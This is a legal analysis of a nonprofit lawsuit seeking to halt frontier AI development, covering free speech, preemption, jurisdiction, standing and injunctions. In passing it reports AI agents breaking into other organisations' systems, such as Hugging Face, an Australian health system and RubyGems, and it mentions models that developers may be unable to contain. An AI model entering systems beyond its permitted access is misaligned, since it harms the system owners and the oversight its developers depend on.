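*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Scher is one of the MIRI researchers who want a worldwide halt, and he and Alex Mark set out to find restrictions that would survive in court. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, because people read, teach and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody uses weights to communicate with another person. They also think it protects text that a person uses a model to write.

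If a court decides that AI development is speech, whether a restriction survives depends largely on what kind it is. Courts almost never allow a prior restraint, which is an order that stops speech before it happens. The table shows how Mark and Scher expect different restrictions to fare in that case.

| Restriction | How a court would probably treat it | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and other hardware | Not speech | Nothing under the First Amendment |
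| Licences that depend on safety tests | An administrative prior restraint | Clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a government that has to justify each refusal |
| A moratorium on development | Close to a classic prior restraint | Probably the same proof as for a ban on publication |
| A ban on publishing AI research | A classic prior restraint | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

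The nonprofits want a judge to impose a moratorium by injunction, which is the most typical form of prior restraint. A licensing law would be legally safer. Mark and Scher find "no clear precedent that speculative risks—even existential ones" can justify a prior restraint. They discuss *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was already well known, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated anything destructive. The break-ins since then give a judge more evidence of danger, but they are far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

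The nonprofits can argue, with good reason, that a company isn't speaking to anyone when it trains a model inside a data centre. An order against training would leave its engineers free to publish papers, share code and criticise the order. Courts have also restrained code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that film studios had won against a website that posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but upheld the injunction because it targeted the program's function and not any message. However, the studios were enforcing a specific copyright statute, and the nonprofits have no comparably specific statute to enforce.

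If a judge treated the freeze in the same way, the nonprofits would have to show that it served an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as an important interest, since courts have accepted road safety and saving energy. The breadth of the freeze would be harder to justify, because it would cover even a model that improved only at chess.

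xAI has gone furthest in arguing that training is expression. In 2026 it challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and said that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", its chatbot, to express the state's view of fairness. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes the claim. It is more plausible against a law about what a model says than against a freeze, which would apply whatever the model's opinions were.

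Mark and Scher's analysis is useful but tentative. MIRI published their paper with a note describing it as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

An order against releasing a model raises the separate question of whether the model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered this in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) reports that the judge rejected this defence because a speaker has to intend to say something, and that she let the mother sue over the chatbot as a defective product. Dinçer works for a group that helped bring the case, and her account makes the ruling sound firmer than it was. The judge said only that she was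 not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The mother settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Another case, *xAI v. Bonta*, may produce an appeal ruling soon. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summary as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely, because it helps customers choose between models. xAI also claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, but it described them only in general terms. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent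 difficulty.

Bernal's ruling was preliminary, and xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit's judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's case on 18 November. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. The court doesn't approve every disclosure law, though. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* describes a decision that let California make companies report their own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change.

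A win for California would help the nonprofits only a little, because requiring a company to describe its product is much milder than stopping it from building the next one. LASST, whose founder is one of the nonprofits' lawyers, filed a brief supporting AB 2013 with 28 scholars and civil society groups. According to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the brief presents disclosure as the "lightest touch" form of AI regulation. This is a sensible defense of AB 2013, but the companies could quote it against a freeze, which is close to the heaviest form of regulation.

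### Whether federal policy overrides state law

President Trump wants one light national standard for AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force will argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise illegal, according to a department memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

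The executive order cannot block a nuisance suit by itself. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power, but a president's instructions to his own officials cannot. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself barred the states from regulating fares and routes. The order is also aimed at state AI laws, whereas California's nuisance statute is a general law dating from 1872.

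The administration has also tried other methods against state AI laws. In March 2026 it published a framework for a national law, and in July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department also joined xAI's suit against Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law required unconstitutional discrimination. Even if correct, that argument would have little bearing on nuisance cases. Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court had ruled.

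The Justice Department has had less success in stopping lawsuits. In 2025 it sued Hawaii to prevent the state from suing energy companies over climate change. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit in its *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026), the government lacked standing because its injury depended on a chain of guesses about what Hawaii would claim, whether it would win and how the companies would react. The government could still file a brief supporting the AI companies in the nonprofits' case.

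A federal statute would be a more serious threat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers to publish risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, which probably include nuisance law and the UCL. But a UCL claim based on a violation of SB 53 might fail, because SB 53 covers many of the same areas as the Act. Trahan's rewrite of the Act would make such a claim less likely to fail.

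The industry's case for a national rule doesn't depend on the executive order. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate on 1 December that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. In the suits against OpenAI, for example, a Florida judge could require the company to get outside approval for new models while a Kansas judge required it to prove that self-improving models share human values, and OpenAI would have to satisfy both. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that the states had acted because Congress had not. He also objected to suspending state powers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

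### Whether a state court can control training elsewhere

A court with authority over a company can order it to stop doing something in another state or country. California's courts have that authority over Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for almost any claim, because all four are headquartered there. If a California court ordered one of them to stop a training run and the company moved the run to Texas or Norway, it would still be violating the order, and the judge could fine it. SpaceX is headquartered in Texas, so it could argue that the claims against it have too little to do with its business in California for the state's courts to hear them.

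The companies have a better argument about the geographic reach of the UCL itself. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that employees of a Californian company who lived outside the state could not use the UCL to claim unpaid overtime for work they had done in other states. A developer could argue that the UCL likewise does not cover training a model in Tennessee. The nonprofits would answer that the people who design the model and decide to train it are in California.

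Florida is in a weaker position. OpenAI offers ChatGPT there, so Florida's courts can hear claims that it harmed Floridians, but an order to stop training models in other states would go well beyond those claims. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change its lawful conduct elsewhere. A Florida judge could avoid this problem by barring OpenAI from offering unapproved models in Florida. Hunt wanted a similar order in Hawaii, but it would not stop development.

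xAI raised a related objection to Colorado's law, which it said applied to any AI system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer built it. States may not burden trade with the rest of the country too heavily, but the Supreme Court reads this limit narrowly. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. That law was about pork sold in California. A freeze would also cover a model that its developer never sold to anyone, so the companies could distinguish the case.

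Opponents can also argue that a judge might have trouble telling whether the companies were obeying. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but from outside the building it can look much like answering customers' questions. A developer could also improve an existing model in many small steps, none of which looks like a major training run. Courts have used experts to check compliance before. The Supreme Court appointed a university scientist to inspect one of the Tennessee smelters. In its 2002 antitrust settlement with the government, Microsoft agreed to pay for a committee of three experts with access to its source code. AI companies, though, would probably resist such inspections to protect their trade secrets.

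### Whether other developers would take over

Politicians often object that a halt would let China win. "There's only going to be one winner here", Trump said when he signed the December order, and he expected it to be the United States or China. He added that America was "winning by a lot", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). If he was right, a short pause would harm America less than his argument implies.

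In 2025, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI thought the American lead was much smaller. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. If they were right, a one-year freeze would probably give China the lead. Their estimate is strong evidence against a long American freeze because they want development to stop. But it predates the newest models, and the gap could have grown or shrunk since.

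How quickly a Chinese company could move ahead after catching up depends partly on its access to advanced chips. American export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China, but some may still get through. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China.

Open-weight models are even harder for a court to control, because anyone can download their weights. A judge could order Meta not to publish a new model, but could not recall one that people around the world had already copied. A company outside the lawsuit could also take a strong Chinese open-weight model and train it further in the United States.

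The defendants' American rivals may be a bigger problem for the nonprofits than their Chinese ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have the money and computing power to train large models, and none of them is a defendant. If the five companies stopped, some of their best engineers could join a competitor within weeks. An injunction covers anyone who knowingly helps a defendant to evade it, but not an independent company that hires the defendant's former staff. In *Hunt*, a case against OpenAI alone, the judge noted that similar companies "could continue operating here". The nonprofits have reduced this problem by suing five companies. They could add more, but would need evidence against each one.

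Whether this objection is decisive depends on the kind of catastrophe someone fears. If the main danger is that a hostile government uses powerful AI as a weapon, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and an American freeze could make things worse. But an American winner would be no safer than a Chinese one against the danger of a model escaping everyone's control, unless it was also more careful. If that is the main danger, delaying the world's most advanced model by six months would be worth something even if America lost its lead. The nonprofits mostly fear loss of control, which explains why they find the argument about China unpersuasive.

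Opponents also point to the benefits people would lose. The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, almost all of it from taxes on the growth that faster AI adoption would bring. Broadband Breakfast cautions that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure is also a poor measure of what a freeze on development would cost, because companies could keep selling their existing models, which many businesses have barely begun to use.

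The main harm of a freeze would be the loss of whatever the next models could have done. If a better model would have helped researchers find a cancer drug three years earlier, patients whom the drug could have saved would die in those three years. Nobody can calculate either that loss or the chance of a catastrophe with any confidence. Opponents can fairly add that the loss would keep growing, because the nonprofits' freeze has no end date and the companies might never be able to prove that their technology is under control.

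### The cost of losing

People who share the nonprofits' fears also have to consider that a failed suit could make later ones harder to win. When Judge Chhabria dismissed one of the earlier cases against OpenAI in 2024, he accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" but told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge in *Hunt* quoted that remark when she dismissed that case the following year. Chhabria's ruling did not bind her, but it gave her a ready-made reason to treat the next plaintiff's fears as a matter of policy rather than law.

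Some court losses would be easier to reverse than others. A California appeal court ruling that the UCL does not apply to AI training would bind the state's trial courts, but the legislature could change the statute. No legislature could overrule a ruling that the First Amendment protects training, and developers would use it against the Sanders bill, any future licensing law and perhaps parts of SB 53. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection, and to write laws that would still be upheld.

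The nonprofits can reduce this risk by asking for a narrower order as an alternative to the freeze, such as one that covers only how the companies test their agents. A judge could grant that order without deciding whether training a model is speech. If the nonprofits lose on constitutional grounds in the trial court, they should consider carefully whether to appeal, because a published appeal decision would bind many later cases, while the trial judge's ruling binds only the parties.

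## Whether a nonprofit has the right to sue

A judge may never consider whether frontier AI is dangerous if the claimant has no right to sue. Whether the four nonprofits have that right depends heavily on which court hears the case. They would very probably lose on this point in federal court. They have a reasonable argument in a California court, because the state's highest court has let an organisation sue over staff time it spent responding to a company's conduct.

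### The federal test

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out what a claimant has to show:

- an injury that is concrete, affects the claimant personally, and has either happened or is imminent
- a link between that injury and what the defendant did
- a likelihood that winning the case would cure or prevent the injury

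Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from part of the Endangered Species Act. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of rare animals and hoped to go back, but had made no plans. The court held that an intention to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is even less helpful to plaintiffs who fear a harm they cannot yet prove. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The court said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs were guessing that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a judge's approval, and intercept a call they were on. Some of them had started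 flying abroad to talk in person, but the court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

A nonprofit that sues over a feared AI catastrophe has to guess that a developer will train a more capable model, that the model will escape or fall into the wrong hands, that the safeguards will fail, and that the harm will reach the nonprofit. The fact that everyone else would suffer too matters little, because the Supreme Court said in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that a concrete injury can count even if many people share it. The nonprofit would have more trouble proving that the catastrophe is imminent.

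### Why spending money on a cause is not enough

It used to be easier for nonprofits to sue in federal court. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a property company in Virginia told black people that it had no flats available while offering the same flats to white people. A local nonprofit that helped people find housing said the lies had undermined its counselling and forced it to spend money on uncovering the discrimination. The Supreme Court let the nonprofit sue, and some lower courts later extended the ruling to organisations that had merely moved staff and money into opposing a policy.

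*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) largely ended nonprofits' ability to gain standing, the right to sue, by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said they had paid for studies of the drug, petitioned the agency and informed the public, at the expense of their other work. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant does. Otherwise, it said, any organisation could challenge almost any federal policy it disliked by spending a single dollar to oppose it.

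The court left *Havens* in place but called it an unusual case. The property company's lies had directly damaged a service the nonprofit already provided, much as a manufacturer damages a shop by selling it defective goods. A nonprofit that ran a telephone helpline might still rely on *Havens* if an AI agent broke into its systems and deleted its records. A nonprofit that writes reports and lobbies Congress about AI is much more like the medical associations.

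### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt's case against OpenAI shows how a federal judge applies these rules to AI. Hunt is a public policy lawyer and a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He wrote in Scientific American that he had spent two years trying to persuade Hawaii's legislators to create an Office of AI Safety. When that failed, he sued OpenAI on 6 May 2025, representing himself.

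Hunt brought five claims under Hawaii law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn, and negligent design. He asked that OpenAI stay out of Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its computing resources to safety research, as it had once promised. He also requested an emergency order, but the judge never considered it because Hunt replaced his complaint two weeks later and did not refile the request.

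The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint on 17 September 2025. Judge Jill Otake found that Hunt had described only possible harms. She italicised the words that showed this in his claims that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and has the "potential" to make inequality worse. Hunt had also not explained how any of this would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii.

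Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. In response, Otake cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer expert sued the defence secretary because he feared that the military's computers could start a nuclear war by mistake. A federal appeals court held that his professional insight did not give him standing. This is a discouraging precedent for AI safety researchers, because the danger was enormous and the claimant understood it better than most people.

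Otake also doubted that an order against OpenAI would help, since its competitors could keep operating in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases even though other countries would keep emitting them. Otake replied that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, which gives campaigners another reason to ask for a citizen-suit clause.

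Otake dismissed the public trust claim for good. Hawaii's constitution requires the state to protect its natural resources, but Hunt had sued a private company. He pointed out that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. She let him rewrite the other four claims by 8 October, because he could conceivably describe an injury of his own.

Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for a restraining order. On 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). It is unclear how the case ended.

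Hunt might have done better in a state court. He cited decisions in which, he said, Hawaii's Supreme Court had recognised the standing of people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue. Otake did not dispute his reading of them, but said that anyone who sues in federal court has to meet the stricter federal test.

### What California requires

California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the public without having suffered any loss. Stop Youth Addiction, for example, could sue over cigarettes it had never bought. Some lawyers abused the rule. One Beverly Hills firm accused many small businesses, many of them car repair shops, of minor violations and then demanded money to settle. In 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are suing over.

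The most important decision for organisations since then is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents physicians, accused the health insurer Aetna of illegally threatening to drop physicians who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association had not lost any customers or paid Aetna anything, but its staff had spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and advising physicians about it. The California Supreme Court held that staff time has value, and that an organisation loses money or property when it has to use that time to respond to a company's conduct.

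The court attached several conditions:

1. The organisation must have a genuine mission that it did not invent for the lawsuit.
2. The company's practice must threaten that mission.
3. The organisation must have spent money or staff time responding to the practice.
4. The spending must be separate from the cost of suing or preparing to sue.

An organisation also has to rely on its own losses. In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009), the same court held that a union could not use the UCL to sue over its members' losses, even if the members assigned their claims to it. Public Citizen therefore cannot qualify to sue by finding a member whose computer an AI agent has damaged.

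The four nonprofits clearly wrote their complaint with *Aetna* in mind. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. That allegation may be enough to survive a demurrer. Later, the nonprofits would have to prove the diversion with timesheets, budgets and plans for the projects they gave up.

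Public Citizen should find this easiest. Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, so nobody can claim it invented its consumer-protection mission for this case, and it has plenty of other work to divert staff from. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder task, because the companies can say it planned to campaign about AI anyway and so diverted nothing. If one nonprofit qualifies, though, the case can continue even if the judge dismisses the other three.

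The nonprofits also have to connect their spending to the particular conduct they want to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build better versions of themselves, over and over
- trying to create artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
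- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

If Public Citizen's staff spent a month explaining the Hugging Face attack to worried consumers, that would be good evidence of a loss from hacking, but weaker evidence of a loss from the development of superintelligence, which does not exist yet. The halt depends mainly on the first two practices. A judge could decide that the nonprofits have standing to challenge the hacking and escapes but not the development of better models, which would leave them with a much smaller case.

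A nonprofit would also need to link its losses to each company it sues. Time spent on OpenAI's break-ins, for example, is not a loss caused by Meta. The nonprofit would need records showing what it did about each defendant, and a general campaign against the industry may be hard to divide by company.

The companies may also challenge *Aetna*. Proposition 64 says that the voters wanted to stop lawyers from suing for clients who lack an injury "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". When the California Supreme Court decided *Aetna*, many federal courts still accepted diverted resources as an injury. A year later, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* made it much harder to sue on that basis in federal court, and the companies can argue that California should now follow. The nonprofits can reply that *Aetna* interpreted the words "lost money or property" in a state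 statute, and that a federal ruling about the Constitution does not change what those words mean. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna*, but the California Supreme Court could reconsider it on appeal.

The association took 11 years to establish its right to sue. It filed its case in 2012 and lost on standing in the trial court and the first appeal. After winning in the state's highest court, it still had to prove that Aetna's policy was illegal. The law is now clearer, but the AI companies could still spend years contesting the facts.

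### Special injury in public nuisance cases

A private person who sues directly for public nuisance in California has to show a special injury, and money spent on a response may not be enough. Courts usually take this to mean a different kind of harm from the one the public suffers, not just more of it. The idea goes back to a 16th-century English case about a blocked road. A judge said that someone hurt by riding into a ditch dug across a highway could sue, but travellers who merely had to go another way could not.

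In *Burgess v. M/V Tamano* (1973), a federal judge let commercial fishermen and clam diggers sue for public nuisance after an oil spill in Casco Bay, Maine, because the oil had interfered with their livelihoods. He dismissed the claims of local businesses that had lost tourists, because the whole community had suffered from the drop in trade.

In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners next to John Wayne Airport sued over its jet-fuel tanks, which they feared would explode. A California appeal court rejected their public nuisance claim because everyone else nearby faced the same danger. That reasoning would probably defeat a direct nuisance claim by a nonprofit that fears human extinction. In federal court, by contrast, a widely shared injury can be enough to sue if it is concrete and imminent.

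Some legal scholars think the special injury rule makes little sense when a claimant wants a court order rather than money, because the rule protects defendants from thousands of small claims for damages, whereas one order can stop a nuisance for everybody. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, suggests letting some people sue for an injunction on the public's behalf without a special injury. California's judges have less room to adopt this approach because a statute imposes the requirement.

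### Moving the case to federal court

The AI companies might want to remove the case to federal court because the federal test is stricter. They might also prefer federal court because its judges demand more factual detail in a complaint and its juries normally have to be unanimous, whereas nine of twelve jurors are enough in a California civil case. A dispute about which court should hear the case would also give the companies more time to continue training.

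To remove a case from state to federal court, a defendant usually has to show either that the parties are citizens of different states or that the case arises under federal law. The first ground is generally unavailable if any defendant is a citizen of the state where the claimant sued. Four of the five companies are based in California, so the companies could not easily use that ground in a suit filed there.

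The nonprofits have also made the second ground difficult for the companies to use by relying on California's laws and policies. Duane Morris (2025), a law firm, describes the test in an account of New York's suit against the insurer Allstate over a data breach. A state-law claim belongs in federal court only if it necessarily raises a federal issue, the parties actually dispute that issue, the issue is substantial, and a federal court can decide it without upsetting the balance between federal and state courts. The judge recommended sending the Allstate case back to state court. The companies would have a better argument for removal if the four nonprofits had relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act instead of California's computer-access law.

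The companies will probably argue that the First Amendment protects AI development, but a federal defence does not let them move a case from state to federal court. The federal issue normally has to be part of the claimant's own case. A state judge can decide the First Amendment question, and the companies could ask the US Supreme Court to review the decision.

If the companies found a ground for removing the case to federal court and then showed that the nonprofits had no injury under federal law, the case would go back to state court. Under federal law, a removed case "shall be remanded" if the court lacks jurisdiction over it. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), holding that a claimant's lack of federal standing was a reason to return her case to state court, not to dismiss it. A company that removes a case also has to show that the federal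 court can hear it, so it would have to argue that the nonprofits have standing, which is the opposite of what it wants a judge to find.

Hunt lost this protection by starting in federal court. If he had sued in a Hawaii state court and OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, a finding that he lacked the injury federal courts require would have sent the case back to the state court, where the rules on standing are more generous.

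The US Supreme Court could still review a case that a nonprofit wins in state court. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), taxpayers and a teachers' association persuaded Arizona's courts that the state had leased its mineral land unlawfully. They would not have had standing to sue in federal court, but the Supreme Court heard the mining companies' appeal because the judgment had injured the companies. An AI company ordered to halt development could use the same argument to bring its constitutional objections to the Supreme Court.

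### What happened in Florida

OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court. A state is not a citizen of any state, so the company could not rely on the parties being citizens of different states and needed a federal issue. It removed the case on 2 July 2026, relying on one of the ten counts, which accuses it of collecting children's data without the parental notice and consent that a federal privacy rule requires. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said that applying the rule to AI raised a new question of federal law, and that Congress had told state attorneys general to enforce the rule only in federal court.

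Florida had tried to prevent this by stating in its complaint that it was not making any federal claim. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case. OpenAI's brief cited three similar state cases, against Meta, TikTok and Discord, all of which federal judges had sent back to state court. It cited them only to show that those judges had not made the companies pay the states' legal costs.

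Judge Aileen Cannon sent Florida's case back to state court in September. She held that Florida's use of a federal rule to prove a violation of its consumer-protection law did not give her jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). She also rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine that applies when Congress has taken over a subject so fully that even a state-law claim counts as federal. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* quotes her finding that OpenAI "clearly" failed to meet the requirements. OpenAI's attempt to move the case to federal court took about ten weeks, and Florida asked for its order on new models less than three weeks after the case returned.

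If a defendant had no reasonable basis for removal, a judge can make it pay the other side's costs. Florida asked for this, though it is unclear whether it succeeded. A Georgia radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation made the same request. The federal appeals court that covers both states set aside a decision that OpenAI did not have to pay, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Sends OpenAI Fee Fight Back To District Court*. These costs are trivial for a frontier developer, so they are unlikely to discourage it from seeking a delay.

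Cannon's ruling does not bind a judge in California, but it should encourage the four nonprofits, whose complaint appears to depend less on federal law than Florida's. The companies have 30 days after they formally receive the complaint to move the case to federal court.

### Who has the clearest standing

An organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered is in a much stronger position than any of the four nonprofits. Hugging Face can point to a break-in that OpenAI admits, and presumably to the cost of investigating and repairing it. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) also mentions the intrusion into an Australian government health system, and foreign governments can generally sue in American courts. Hugging Face and the Australian government would both have an injury under the federal test, a loss of money under the UCL and, for a nuisance claim, a harm different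 from the public's.

Ruby Central, an American charity that has long run the RubyGems service, may itself have been a victim when OpenAI's agents disrupted the service in May. If it had to pay engineers to restore RubyGems, it could sue over that cost without having to argue that it diverted resources. Its claim would resemble the housing counsellors' in *Havens*, because the agents interfered with a service it already provided.

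Relatives of people who have died can also sue. The family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed in the shooting at Florida State University, is suing OpenAI in federal court, according to WLRN. But their complaint is about what ChatGPT told the gunman. An order requiring the chatbot to refuse questions like the gunman's would address that complaint without stopping OpenAI from training a new model.

A past injury may not be enough to get a court order against future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had stopped Adolph Lyons for a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would similarly have to show a federal judge that another attack on it was likely. OpenAI's repeated incidents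 would help show this, especially if its agents had returned to the same target.

The UCL is more useful. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a private claimant who has lost money or property can ask for an injunction that mainly protects the public. Hugging Face could therefore use its own loss to seek an order protecting any system OpenAI's agents might enter next. It would still have to persuade the judge that stopping new models was a proper response to a break-in.

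### Acting as the victim's lawyer or funder

A nonprofit without standing can offer free lawyers to someone who has it, and the Supreme Court has strongly protected this work. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), it held that Virginia could not stop the NAACP from finding parents and children who wanted to challenge school segregation and providing them with lawyers. In *In re Primus* (1978), a lawyer working with the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to a woman who had been sterilised as a condition of receiving public medical help, offering to represent her for free. South Carolina reprimanded the lawyer for seeking clients, but the Supreme Court reversed the reprimand because she was acting to advance a cause rather than to earn a fee. An AI safety nonprofit could write to RubyGems' operators with a similar offer.

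A nonprofit could also recruit the victims as members. In federal court, an organisation can sue for its members if at least one of them has standing, the case fits the organisation's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. Students for Fair Admissions challenged Harvard's admissions policy this way, on behalf of members who were rejected applicants, and won in the Supreme Court in 2023. A nonprofit whose members included several hacked companies could ask for an injunction on the same basis, though not under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

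If a victim already has lawyers, the nonprofit can help pay them. The investor Peter Thiel spent about $10 million on lawsuits against the website publisher Gawker, including one by the wrestler Hulk Hogan, who won $140 million in 2016. The judgment drove Gawker into bankruptcy. California has never adopted the old English rules against paying for another person's lawsuit, but some states still restrict such funding.

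The client controls a lawsuit even when someone else pays for it. American professional rules forbid a funder from interfering with the lawyer's judgment, and only the client can decide whether to settle. OpenAI could offer Hugging Face compensation and promise to isolate its tests properly. Hugging Face's lawyers would have to tell the company about the offer, and if it accepted, the case would end, along with the request for a halt. Hugging Face also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers, because it depends on them to use its platform. A charity such as Ruby Central might be more willing to refuse a settlement, but it would have to put its own work first, and it may not believe that AI development should stop.

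## Whether a court will restrain a harm that has not happened

Even a claimant with a clear right to sue must persuade a judge to act before the harm occurs. American courts often restrain future harm, but usually when the claimant can show what the defendant is about to do and what will result. Nobody can yet show this for an AI model that has not been built. A nonprofit may therefore have enough evidence to win some orders, but not a freeze on development.

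### What a claimant must prove before trial

The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental nonprofit, wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise can injure whales. The lower courts had imposed limits because they saw a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which is harm that money cannot make good later. The Supreme Court said that a possibility was not enough. To get a preliminary injunction, a claimant has to show that:

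1. it is likely to win at trial
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before then if the judge does nothing
3. the balance of hardship favours it
4. the order would be in the public interest

The court then lifted the two limits the Navy had challenged, mainly because it thought realistic submarine training mattered more than the whales. AI companies could make a similar argument about competition with China.

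California judges ask how likely the claimant is to win, and whether it would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. They do not treat likely harm as a separate requirement. A claimant who is strong on one question can be weaker on the other, as Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) explains in a case against OpenAI. In *Robbins v. Superior Court* (1985), the Supreme Court of California said the claimant needs only a "reasonable probability" of winning.

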